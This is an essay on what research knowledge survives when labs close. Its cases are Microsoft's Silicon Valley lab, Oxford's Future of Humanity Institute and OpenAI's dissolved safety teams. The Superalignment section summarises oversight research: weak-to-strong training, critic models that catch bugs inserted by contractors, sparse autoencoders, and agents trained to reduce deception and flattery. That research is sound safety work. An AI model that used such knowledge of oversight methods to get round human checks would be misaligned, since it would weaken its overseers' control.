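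Microsoft removed every mention of the laboratory from its website within days, according to Computational Complexity's *Goodbye MSR-SVC* (2014), though a commenter later reported that a page was back. The number of staff is also uncertain. *Goodbye MSR-SVC* gives 50 researchers, Microsoft's profile of the director, *Roy Levin*, gives about 65, and Bailis's *MSR Silicon Valley Systems Projects I Have Loved* (2014) gives 75. One reason may be that the old staff page, as commenters pointed out, omitted some people and still listed others who had left.

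Academics protested the closure in an open letter. Their main complaint was that Microsoft should have kept the researchers on until academic jobs came up again in September 2015 (Computational Complexity, *MSR SVC Letters*, 2014). They also suggested that Microsoft pay for temporary places at universities (IEEE Spectrum, *Scientific Community Blasts Microsoft for Closing of Silicon Valley Lab*). Microsoft's head of research replied that the company was cutting 18,000 jobs and still had more than 1,000 people in its research laboratories (Shum, in *Microsoft Open Letter to Academic Research Community*). Welsh (2014), in *You'll be fine in Silicon Valley*, thought the professors were wrong about the researchers' job prospects and about the effect on research generally.

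Welsh was largely right about the jobs. Singer and Malkhi write that by early 2015 the researchers had moved to universities and leading technology companies, including VMware, where Malkhi worked. Reingold later became a professor at Stanford, according to The Stanford Daily's *Fresh Faculty*. But Singer and Malkhi write that the "critical mass" they had formed at Microsoft "was lost forever".

The author lists of two Google papers from 2016 suggest that the loss was smaller than that. One paper describes how to train neural networks with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had developed the idea while Dwork was at the Silicon Valley laboratory, and four of the paper's seven authors had worked there. The other paper describes TensorFlow, Google's software for machine learning. Four of its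 authors had also been among the six who wrote the laboratory's 2013 paper on Naiad, a system for spreading a computation over many machines. Within two years, parts of the old teams were working together again at one competitor, Google.

Microsoft probably lost more than the field did. It kept using the laboratory's method of storing data in the cloud with fewer spare copies, which one developer said had yielded "100s of millions of dollars". But Singer and Malkhi note that Microsoft had not used differential privacy, while Apple and Google were adopting it. Reingold complained that Microsoft had "carelessly lost" projects that it had valued only months before.

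Easy access to colleagues in other specialities may have been the hardest thing to replace. *Farewell Microsoft-Research Silicon Valley Lab* (Reingold, 2014) drew dozens of comments from former interns and visitors. One had spent about a month on a problem with a mentor and was partly stuck. Over lunch with a third researcher, Li Zhang, they discovered that Zhang knew exactly the tools they needed. They could not have asked for these tools because they did not know the tools existed. Another commenter doubted that anyone could recreate the lab. The commenters were writing to friends who had just lost their jobs, so they had little reason to dwell on the lab's faults.

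In a note accompanying Reingold's post, Levin traces the laboratory's way of working to Taylor. Singer and Malkhi call VMware's laboratory the fourth in a line that began at PARC. Taylor co-wrote a short paper on managing research, and Levin later published a longer one. Their papers may be clear enough for an outsider to follow, but this history doesn't show that, because both men had worked in an earlier laboratory of the line before founding the next. A researcher who had spent 11 years at Levin's laboratory wrote in Windows on Theory's *Riding the Wheel of Samsara* (2014) that its spirit would live on, even if no single organisation could claim to be its heir.

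### Whether corporate laboratories declined at all

These three cases fit the familiar story that corporate research declined, which Anne Marie Knott and Natalya Vinokurova dispute in *The Report of Corporate Research Labs' Death Was an Exaggeration*. Using directories of American industrial laboratories from 1921 to 1998, they found that the laboratories became larger and more numerous over that period. They also estimated that research productivity was 4.7% to 11% lower at companies with laboratories than at companies without one. Another summary of their work, *The Impact of Industrial Research Labs on Firms' R&D Productivity*, puts the difference at 4.3%. It adds case studies of paired companies in three industries. In each pair, the less productive company had a laboratory that was in some way cut off from the rest of the business.

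The directories end in 1998, so they cannot show whether the number of laboratories fell after that. A count can also miss changes in the work laboratories do. Bell Labs, for example, was open in 1998 and still is, but it no longer does much of the work that made it famous. NBER's *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* reports that many leading American companies withdrew from scientific research, some by closing their laboratories and others by shifting them towards applications. The number of laboratories could well have risen while this happened.

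The productivity result concerns what a laboratory earns for its owner, but much of the benefit can go to others, as PARC shows. The result is therefore more useful for explaining why companies close laboratories than for judging what is lost when they do. The finding about isolation matters for judging the loss, because if a laboratory has little contact with the rest of its company, nobody who stays will be able to continue its work.

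### How AI safety groups differ

AI safety groups seldom patent anything. They publish papers and code, which other researchers can use without a licence, so a case like NCR's is less likely. But nobody is legally required to cite a paper, so citation counts would be a poorer guide than patent citations to who uses a closed group's work. The 9% fall in disk drives is not a usable estimate for AI safety groups.

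Most safety groups are also much smaller and younger than Bell Labs, which had thousands of staff. Microsoft's laboratory is closer in size. In a small group, one departure can remove the only person who knows how something works. But Hoetker and Agarwal found that the inventions of young firms and small teams suffered least when the firm left, which is mildly reassuring about the published work of a group like FHI.

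The industrial cases are probably too hopeful a guide to what happens when AI safety teams dissolve, because frontier labs keep more of their work secret. Researchers at Microsoft's laboratory published freely, so former members could continue their work at Google from widely read papers. A researcher who leaves a frontier lab may have spent years on models and results that the company has never released. At a competitor, that person would have to start again without the models and might not be free to share the earlier findings.

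AI also changes faster than disk drives did. Hoetker and Agarwal chose to study disk drives partly because the underlying technology stayed much the same for 20 years, and even in that field, citations to a patent peaked about four years after the firm applied for it. Convolutional networks were still useful after LeCun's years working on image compression. A method for supervising one generation of AI models may be obsolete before its developers have found new jobs, and if it is still needed, they have much less time to rebuild it.

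## The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute and what was kept

Staff at FHI had more than three years between a hiring freeze and the closure, whereas Microsoft's researchers in Silicon Valley had a weekend to clear their desks. FHI's staff finished a history of the institute just before it shut. But the freeze stopped FHI from replacing people who left, so the group that could contribute to a record kept shrinking during those years.

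### From 40 staff to none

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with a three-year grant from James Martin, a computing entrepreneur. Just before the pandemic it had about 40 staff, plus interns and visitors. In 2018 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million, and the donation behind that grant was then the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which FHI belonged. According to Sandberg, who worked there from 2006 until the end, FHI left a large part of the grant unspent. The faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring, and in 2020 it froze FHI's recruitment and fundraising.

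The hiring freeze hit FHI especially hard because it employed most people on contracts of two or three years. In a personal essay, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg writes that the short contracts "really bit us once we could not hire". He estimates that FHI offered an extension to "maybe about 30%" of those it hired, and new recruits normally replaced the rest. If all 40 staff had been on first contracts and FHI had renewed 30% of them, 12 would have been left after three years. Some staff had been there much longer, so the real decline was probably slower.

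The journalist Tom Ough, who interviewed many of the people involved, recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. Tanya Singh, a senior administrator who sometimes worked 22-hour days, left in June 2022. By then FHI had shrunk to no more staff than in 2017, partly because its AI governance team had left in 2021, so the drop in headcount exaggerates what the field lost. The faculty replaced Singh with a part-time administrator, and FHI held fewer and fewer seminars.

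In 2023 the university suspended Bostrom, FHI's founder, for several months while it investigated a racist email he had written in 1996 and his recent apology for it. It concluded that he did not hold racist views and that the apology was sincere. During the suspension he was not allowed to contact his colleagues, so he could not help them plan for FHI's future. Late that year the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, learned in March 2024 that FHI was closing when a university IT worker came to his desk and told him he would have to return his computer. The institute closed on 16 April.

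Senior staff had looked for a way out and discussed hiring a chief executive, joining an Oxford college, moving to the physics faculty, and leaving the university. They did none of these, partly because they valued the connection with Oxford. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. FHI still had most of its people then, and the governance team soon showed that a group could leave Oxford intact, although the unspent grant might not have moved with them.

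### Disputed causes

In its closure statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) attributed its closure to "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. For example, Sandberg says it took 308 emails to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

The university has said very little. It told Ough that it regularly reviews "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after such a review. Bostrom says officials told him that the university lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute, and that the email had nothing to do with the decision. The chair of the faculty declined to comment.

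Several former members partly blamed FHI itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its former administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In his resignation letter, Cotton-Barratt criticised Bostrom for delegating badly and for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg conceded that FHI put too little effort into university politics and kept its informal structure for too long as it grew. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, pointed to a mismatch between the faculty, which wanted well-cited papers in prestigious journals, and FHI, which wanted ideas that could improve the world. The Global Priorities Institute, which had similar interests but a more conventional academic style, was still open under the same faculty when Ough was writing, which suggests that FHI's subject matter alone was not enough to close it.

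These accounts are compatible, but the faculty's side is missing. The officials who imposed the freeze presumably know what would have persuaded them to lift it. Anyone considering starting a similar institute inside a university would want to know that, and can find out only by asking them.

### What survives

The fullest record is Sandberg's 92-page final report. He calls it an oral history from some of FHI's members, warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete, and adds that colleagues who contributed would have emphasized different things. It covers FHI's history and funding, its findings by topic, its public outreach, and advice for anyone who wants to start a similar institute.

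For some topics, Sandberg also explains why the work stopped, which research groups seldom write down. FHI wound down its research on human enhancement, such as drugs that improve memory, from about 2010. Existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential) and AI seemed more urgent, and the academic debate on enhancement had settled into fixed positions. FHI passed a project on flawed risk models in the insurance industry to another Oxford institute because the project was not a natural fit for FHI. A researcher who wants to take up either subject can at least see that FHI did not stop because it found the work impossible.

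Sandberg's report on FHI's history is unlikely to disappear. Oxford's research repository has held a copy since 12 April 2024, four days before the university closed FHI, and FHI's successor website links to another.

That site, at an address outside the university, also has a reading list of seven books and about 60 papers, arranged by topic, which would save a newcomer a lot of searching. One of its links leads to a book chapter that Ough published in 2025, so somebody was still maintaining the site more than a year after the closure. An editor of the EA Forum's wiki page *Future of Humanity Institute* noted that not much was left of the old site at its original Oxford address.

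Most of what the old site contained is now easiest to find in the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that stores copies of web pages. Sandberg used archived copies of FHI's home page to trace how its stated mission changed between 2005 and 2020, and many of his footnotes link to archived FHI pages. Several of these copies date from 7 April 2024, nine days before the closure.

The book chapter *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) describes the rescue plans and the contents of Cotton-Barratt's letter, neither of which Sandberg mentions in the final report. Ough was an outsider, and Cotton-Barratt showed him the letter on request. A former colleague writing a tribute has good reason to leave out a dispute between friends, so a group that wants an honest record may need someone else to write part of it.

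Ough started too late to answer some questions. FHI's members like to tell how Bostrom won over James Martin at an Oxford dinner for donors, but Martin died in 2013 and Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner happened when. It would be useful to know how an unknown philosopher persuaded a donor to pay for research with no track record, but only a second-hand anecdote remains.

### What the records leave out

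Failed research ideas are the largest gap. Sandberg's section on failures has three paragraphs about running the institute, covering its relations with the university, its communication, and its growth. He does not list the research failures. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* he admits that FHI often "marked a likely mining spot after having broken our tools" and moved on. Anyone returning to those problems would want to know why the earlier attempts failed. Ough mentions a researcher who was briefly overjoyed because he thought he had solved AI safety. Neither writer describes the idea or the mistake in it, though knowing them might save the next person some time.

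Some of this material probably exists in private drafts. In 2019 FHI's members listed possible threats to the institute in a shared document and voted on them. Many entries concerned administration, including a hiring freeze. Another was that "too much of the research ends up on private Google docs" and so has little wider effect. It received 10 votes, compared with 15 for the most popular entry. The document stayed private, and outsiders know of it only because a former member told Ough about it. Members therefore foresaw, five years ahead, both the closure and one of the main ways they would lose knowledge because of it, but apparently nobody was responsible for acting on the list.

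Cotton-Barratt's letter shows one reason people keep frank documents private. He sent it to Bostrom, FHI's staff and some of the institute's allies, hoping it would help FHI improve. It eventually reached the faculty, though not through him, and Bostrom told Ough that this set FHI back administratively by about a year.

The staff also had to give back their computers. On the day he returned his laptop, Sandberg wrote that he had lost part of his "extended mind". Neither he nor Ough says whether anyone copied the computers' files first.

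FHI's whiteboards were harder to save. They covered most of the walls of the main seminar room in its old building, and members left interesting work up for days or weeks. Sandberg often found out what colleagues were working on by reading the main board. If he tried out a calculation there, somebody might stop to criticise it, which sometimes led to a long collaboration. He thinks boards in private offices are much less useful for this because working on a public board invites others to join in. The final report includes photographs of several boards, which preserve some diagrams and equations but not the objections people raised at the boards. Even a recent photograph can be hard to interpret. In his caption to a picture of eight people at a meeting, Sandberg names seven and puts three question marks for the other.

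FHI lost this room in 2021, three years before the institute closed, when it moved to a building shared with several non-profits. The new building had no comparable room, and boxes stood unopened in the offices for months. The pandemic had already sent people home. Much of the learning that happened by chance between members had therefore probably stopped by the time the faculty ended their contracts.

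Newcomers had depended on such encounters. Sandberg describes the staff as a "local memory" from which newcomers picked up ideas and folk knowledge. As senior people left or came to the office less, young researchers had fewer people to ask which questions FHI had already tried to answer.

Much of what the administrators knew is gone as well. Bostrom has said that probably not even FHI's own researchers fully appreciated what its administrators did. Some of their knowledge, such as how to get a payment through Oxford's systems, is of little use elsewhere. But knowing which rules are flexible, whom to ring, and how to word a request so that officials don't misread it would help any unusual group inside a large organisation. Sandberg recommends finding "friendly local translators", but that advice doesn't include how to recognise one.

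FHI's method of choosing people is the best example of tacit knowledge in the narrow sense. The final report describes how FHI took a chance on unusual people, watched them for two or three years and kept the best. It also lists the qualities FHI looked for, including good ideas, intellectual honesty and interest in other disciplines. Almost any research institute would claim to want these. The skill was in judging who had them, and a new director could copy the 30% rate and still keep the wrong people. There is also no evidence that FHI always kept the right ones, since nobody has compared the later work of the people it kept and the people it let go.

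### Unfinished work

FHI's unfinished projects had very different fates, depending mostly on how many people could continue them and where those people worked.

*Grand Futures*, Sandberg's book on what an advanced civilisation could achieve within the laws of physics, depended on him alone. He expanded FHI's research on the subject into a programme in the institute's final years. FHI's website lists five related papers, but Sandberg wrote in 2024 that most of the results were in the unpublished book. Hear This Idea (2023) introduced it as an upcoming book, and 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that interviewed him about it, called it "hopefully forthcoming". In a 2025 Future of Life Institute interview, *What Happens After Superintelligence?*, the host put the manuscript at 1,400 pages. Sandberg said it had been resting on his sofa since 2023 while he wrote a different book, and that he was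 now restarting it.

The closure does not seem to have caused that delay, because he had put the manuscript aside before FHI shut. He told the Future of Life Institute that he now had more people to check his work than before. But the project depends on him alone and would stall if he left. The podcast interviews are a public record of some of his reasoning. If he abandoned the book, those interviews and the papers would be the main guide to a manuscript that few people have read.

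Robert Long led the digital minds programme, which studied whether AI systems could be conscious and what people would owe them if they were. The programme was new when FHI began to shrink, but it produced a major paper in 2023, in which Patrick Butlin, Long and colleagues, many from outside FHI, assessed existing AI systems against each of the leading scientific theories of consciousness. Other researchers can apply the same method to newer models without asking anyone from FHI. Bostrom and Carl Shulman had also published a set of propositions on how society should treat digital minds. Ough reports that people now take the subject more seriously than they did when Bostrom encouraged his staff to start working on it.

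Other work could continue at organisations that were already involved in it. FHI had helped to pioneer surveys of AI researchers about when machines might match human abilities. Katja Grace, who led its best-known survey, also began the project that became AI Impacts, which gathers such forecasts. She and others ran new surveys in 2022 and 2023. Many of the scientists who had attended FHI's 2007 workshop on copying a brain into software met again in Oxford in 2023, at a meeting FHI organised with the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that can hold the next one without FHI.

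Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Jan Kulveit led a team that forecast the spread of the virus, and its website reached 10,000 users a day. He wanted to extend the forecasts to the whole world and warn of a second wave. A donor offered the money, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit planned to hire outside software engineers. The expanded forecasts were never made, so there was nothing from them to archive.

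### Where the people went

Ough and others give the later positions of FHI's best-known members:

| Person or team | Later work |
|---|---|
| AI governance team | Centre for the Governance of AI, independent since 2021 |
| Nick Bostrom | Founder and research director of the Macrostrategy Research Initiative (Clearer Thinking) |
| Anders Sandberg | Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, Stockholm |
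| Toby Ord | Oxford Martin School; also Forethought, a non-profit in Oxford |
| Fin Moorhouse | Forethought |
| Stuart Armstrong | Co-founder of a start-up that aims to build safe AI |
| Eric Drexler | AI governance and strategy |
| Jan Leike | Head of alignment at OpenAI, then Anthropic |

Dozens of others work at AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. The field seems to have kept most of the knowledge held by individuals at FHI. Because FHI let most recruits go after one contract, people who knew its methods had been moving elsewhere for years before it closed.

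Working relationships survived less well, except in the governance team. Bostrom, Sandberg, Ord and Drexler had worked together for over a decade, and all stayed until FHI closed. They now appear to have four different employers. They can still meet, since Sandberg kept his home in Oxford, but a new recruit can no longer learn by listening to all four argue. Ord and his former FHI assistant, Moorhouse, work together again at Forethought.

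The Faculty of Philosophy announced a Human-Centered AI Lab within four months of closing FHI, and promised "big-picture thinking" about AI. Ough assumes the lab was meant to replace FHI. Its staff were all new, so anything it shares with FHI must come from published work or from watching FHI from outside.

### Did the culture spread?

The member who called FHI an "existence proof" in the final report also argues that its intellectual culture has spread through wider networks. But the same member argues that an administrator who copied FHI's organisation would produce only a "cargo cult", with the outward form but not what made it work. If that is right, the field lost less in the closure than it seems, because the culture was the part that mattered and it had already spread beyond the institute.

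FHI's vocabulary has spread to people with no connection to the institute, who now talk about existential risk and information hazards (true facts that could do harm if they became known). But terms are the easiest part of a culture to pass on, because anyone can learn them from a paper. The member presumably meant habits, such as working on a question because it matters even when no journal would publish the answer, and nobody has measured whether those have spread.

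Where such habits exist, they may not have come from FHI. Bostrom and Sandberg had met in the 1990s through the Extropians, an online community interested in radically improving human life through technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later shaped much of the thinking about AI risk, was also a member. FHI staff helped start the blog Overcoming Bias, from which the forum LessWrong grew, and Ord co-founded effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Sandberg writes that effective altruism influenced FHI in return. Because this culture partly predated FHI and developed alongside it, it could be expected to outlive the institute.

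FHI's faults may also have spread. Sandberg thinks that its members came to share a view of the future that needed more challenge, and he hopes for more institutes like FHI that don't think alike. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, was more critical, telling Ough that a good part of FHI's research was of low quality and perhaps even harmful to the understanding of global risk. If she is right, some of what spread would have been better lost. She thinks researchers should study what drives danger across society as a whole instead of sorting it into separate threats such as AI and pandemics.

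The other half of the claim, that nobody can copy the structure, is hard to test because a defender could always blame a copy's failure on having the wrong people. It is also a flattering thing for an FHI member to believe. Parts of the structure clearly mattered. Sandberg himself credits long-term funding with few conditions, protection from university bureaucracy, and short contracts that let FHI take risks on people. Another institute could adopt all three, but it would have to leave out FHI's neglect of its host and its lack of internal organisation, which a faithful copy would include.

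The circumstances would be harder to reproduce. In 2005 hardly anyone else would pay a researcher to think about the risks of advanced AI, so FHI had little competition for the few who wanted to. Today such researchers can choose between AI companies, governments and a dozen non-profits, at much better pay than Oxford's. Sandberg, one of FHI's longest-serving members, is on the staff of the Mimir Center and hopes it will become something like FHI for northern Europe. His presence makes it a better test than the Oxford lab of whether experience can rebuild such a place. If it succeeds, though, it will be hard to tell how much was due to the structure and how much to Sandberg.

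## Safety teams dissolved or reorganised inside AI companies

FHI's staff lost their jobs but could take their research questions elsewhere. When a company absorbs a safety team, the researchers usually keep their jobs, and the company decides whether anyone continues their research. OpenAI has broken up three safety teams since 2024 and reorganised others, so most of what outsiders know about absorbed AI safety teams comes from that company.

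Dissolutions and reorganisations have followed broadly similar steps. The team's leader leaves or takes another post, sometimes after losing influence over senior managers. Managers then divide up the team's tasks, and the researchers go with their tasks or fill vacancies elsewhere. Some tasks, such as testing a model before release, are easy to reassign because another team already does similar work. The research agenda is harder to reassign because somebody has to decide which experiment comes next, notice when a result in one project undermines another, and admit when an approach has failed. If nobody gets that job, the agenda can lapse even if every researcher stays at the company.

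### Superalignment

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. AI companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, but people can't reliably rate work they don't understand. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a four-year deadline for solving the core technical problems. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to find ways of controlling more capable systems. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. It began by absorbing people from OpenAI's previous alignment team and bringing in others from elsewhere in the company.

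OpenAI promised its Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six people familiar with the team's work and reported that it never got close to this. Its allocation in the company's quarterly budget was much smaller, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

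The promise was also vague. One person told Kahn that OpenAI never explained how to count the 20%, which could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. OpenAI had promised the computing power to the problem, not only to this team, so it could also have counted the work it expected from other teams. The pledge covered a share of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, so each time OpenAI's total doubled, the pledged fraction of it would have halved.

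One of Kahn's sources said the shortage stopped the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas. Outsiders don't know what those ideas were. The refused requests presumably describe some of the experiments the team most wanted to run, so they would be useful to a successor, but they are internal documents.

Sutskever lost his influence about six months before OpenAI dissolved the team. In November 2023, as a board member, he voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled and Altman returned. Kahn's sources said Sutskever never came back to work or helped direct the team again. He had been the only team member with enough standing to win arguments over computing power. Most of the sources said the team's shortage of computing power got worse after this, though one said the team had been short from the start.

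Sutskever announced his departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned within days, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) described the team's work as folding into the company's broader research.

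Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that the company needed rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on making later ones safe. If he was right, the absorption also partly changed the company's research priorities. A Superalignment researcher who moved to testing current models would have stopped practising the work that OpenAI had created the team to do.

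In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI that spring, estimated that nearly half of its staff working on the long-term risks of AI had left (Fortune, 2024). His estimate covers more than the Superalignment team. He was a critic of the company, but he had recently worked with the people he was counting.

### What became of its research

Footnotes in three papers attribute them to Superalignment's sub-teams for generalisation, scalable oversight and interpretability. The papers list 22 people in total. Only Leike is on all three, and only Sutskever, Leo Gao and Jeff Wu are on two. This suggests that few people besides Leike knew all three lines of research closely, though author lists are a crude guide to who talked to whom.

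The generalisation team's paper, which Collin Burns and 11 others at OpenAI published in December 2023, introduced a way to score weak-to-strong training. The researchers trained a large model on answers supplied by a small one and measured how much of the difference in ability the large model made up. Suppose the small model gets 60% on a test, and the large one would get 90% if it learned from correct answers. If the large model gets 75% after learning from the small one, it has recovered half of the gap:

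performance gap recovered = (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5

On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was no more capable than GPT-2, a much older model, and nearly 80% when the researchers also trained it to be confident in its own predictions. Results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to how companies train their chatbots.

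Leike and one of his co-authors, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, continued this research at Anthropic. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 paper they co-authored with Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes giving the problem to AI agents. Two human researchers first spent a week improving four of the most promising existing methods, and recovered 23% of the gap between two small, freely available models. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude, recovered 97% after five more days and cost about $18,000. The 97% is not comparable with OpenAI's 80%, because the models and the test were different.

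In a follow-up Anthropic released in August 2026, Claude trained other models to do better on tests for common failures such as deception and flattery. Leike had planned to automate alignment research at OpenAI, so Anthropic is now doing much of what OpenAI set up Superalignment to do.

It is hard to say how much of this depended on what Leike and Kirchner knew. The OpenAI paper and its code were public, and EleutherAI's researchers had already built on them without joining either company. The two men may have contributed mainly their conviction that the problem deserved more work.

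Scalable oversight means using AI models to help people judge the work of other models. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of GPT-4 trained to point out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, described each bug, and rated several critiques of the result. The critic was trained on these ratings. On code containing ChatGPT's own mistakes, contractors preferred the critic's comments to another contractor's in 63% of cases. The critic sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, but contractors working with it found about as many real bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

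The paper by McAleese and colleagues is detailed enough to show what a successor would still need to ask. For example, they told contractors to check that an existing critic missed each inserted bug at least once in three attempts, but did not strictly enforce the rule. A successor could copy the rule, but would have to ask the team how often contractors broke it and whether that mattered. Most of the code also came from OpenAI's own system for training ChatGPT, which outsiders can't use.

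Interpretability researchers try to work out what is happening inside a model. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used a second, simpler network to break down a model's internal activity into features, hoping that people could recognise what each one stood for. The second network had a very large stock of features, but at any one time it kept only a fixed number of the strongest and set the rest to zero.

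Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of the features in large networks of this kind could stop responding to any input during training if nothing was done to prevent it. Two changes to the training kept the figure to 7% in their largest network, which had 16 million features and was used to analyse GPT-4. A team can easily fail to share such techniques without meaning to, but the paper explains both. It also gives a successor some idea of how much the method missed. When the researchers replaced part of GPT-4's activity with their network's reconstruction, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of the computing power.

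Gao and colleagues released their code, a set of trained networks for GPT-2, and a viewer for features from both GPT-2 and GPT-4. Outsiders can therefore browse the features the team found in GPT-4 but can run the experiments only on GPT-2. The team thanks David Farhi in the acknowledgements for supporting the project after its leaders left, so someone at OpenAI took responsibility for finishing it.

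A fourth paper, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), came out in July. It describes a method for training models to write solutions to school mathematics problems that are easier for others to check. The acknowledgements thank Jeff Wu, who worked on the interpretability paper, and Jenny Nitishinskaya, who worked on the critic paper, which suggests that people on the different lines of research had continued to help each other.

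| Work released after May 2024 | Date | What others can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI | June 2024 | Code, networks trained on GPT-2, and a viewer for features of GPT-2 and GPT-4 |
| McAleese and colleagues, at OpenAI | Summer 2024 | Training procedure and the questions put to contractors |
| *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, at OpenAI | July 2024 | Training method |
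| Wen and colleagues, at Anthropic | 2026 | Code for the automated researchers |

The three OpenAI papers appeared within about ten weeks of the dissolution, so the researchers must have done most of the work before it. OpenAI deserves credit for letting them finish and publish. But the papers don't show whether any of the reassigned researchers could start a similar project. Superalignment also appears to have no equivalent of Sandberg's final report on FHI, though OpenAI had hoped in 2023 that even a failure would produce findings to help others plan.

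### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage led a team that advised OpenAI on how ready the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at OpenAI, and wrote on leaving that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready. The company disbanded the team and divided its members among other departments, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry.

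An advisory team has little to hand over besides its reports. A successor would also want to know which executives had listened to the team, which recommendations they had rejected, and why. Brundage and the executives know the answers, but the executives have little reason to write them down.

Altman had announced another new team, Mission Alignment, the month before Brundage left. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that its job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In February 2026 the company confirmed that it had moved the team's seven members to other roles. Their leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist", then left the company in July after nine years.

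Journalists disagree about what OpenAI's Mission Alignment team was for. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes OpenAI's description of its focus as AI systems that are "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", which sounds like technical research. Gizmodo wrote that it seemed to be the successor to Superalignment. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* lists it, together with AGI Readiness, as a predecessor of Preparedness, although Preparedness existed before Mission Alignment. If reporters who follow the company can't tell which team took over which work, an outside researcher with a question about Superalignment's work would have trouble finding the right person to ask.

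### Merging safety into research

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told colleagues that he was leaving. He had joined in 2021 and had worked on model alignment, systems that reward models for following written rules, and tests for dangerous abilities. Zeff reported in Wired that Saachi Jain would replace him on an interim basis. Jain had led safety teams at OpenAI before, which probably made the handover easier. Stan points out that OpenAI had already put its safety organisation under a research lead once in the previous two years.

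Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported two more departures that summer. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August after less than a year. Over a little more than two years, the following people stopped leading safety work at OpenAI:

| Leader | Responsibility | Gave it up | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
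| Ilya Sutskever | Superalignment | May 2024 | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence, an AI company |
| Jan Leike | Superalignment | May 2024 | Anthropic |
| Aleksander Mądry | Preparedness | July 2024 | Research on AI reasoning at OpenAI |
| John Schulman | Alignment | August 2024 | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines Lab |
| Miles Brundage | AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Left OpenAI |
| Lilian Weng | Safety systems | November 2024 | Thinking Machines Lab |
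| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Preparedness | Spring 2025 | Healthcare AI at OpenAI |
| Joshua Achiam | Mission Alignment | February 2026 | Chief futurist, then left OpenAI |
| Johannes Heidecke | Safety systems | July 2026 | Left OpenAI |
| Dylan Scandinaro | Preparedness | By August 2026 | Unclear |

Mądry and Candela moved to other work inside OpenAI, where their successors could still consult them. Candela had helped prepare a new version of the company's rules on catastrophic risk before he moved, so some of what he knew was in writing. Successors to most of the others would have to ask someone at another company. OpenAI lost more people who could explain earlier decisions when it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

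### Preparedness

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in October 2023 to assess catastrophic risks from its most capable models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. OpenAI published more of this team's method than of any other safety team's. The Preparedness Framework, first published that December, describes how the company tracks these risks and what it will do when a model reaches a given level.

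The team's structure was already changing in April 2025, when a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams shared the preparedness work. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, had taken over deciding which safeguards a model needed. Its leader would change every year to balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with fresh views. Frontier labs rarely say publicly how they plan to keep such knowledge. Agarwal was the first leader under this arrangement, and her departure in July 2026 would have tested it, but OpenAI has not explained how she handed over the role.

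Obsolete also quotes a former employee who complained that groups kept details of safety procedures to themselves: "I could never really tell what we had promised." Former staff can sometimes remember a company's commitments better than the people who work there. When OpenAI published the second version of the framework, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher, noticed that it had dropped a promise to test models specially trained to do better in dangerous fields such as bioengineering.

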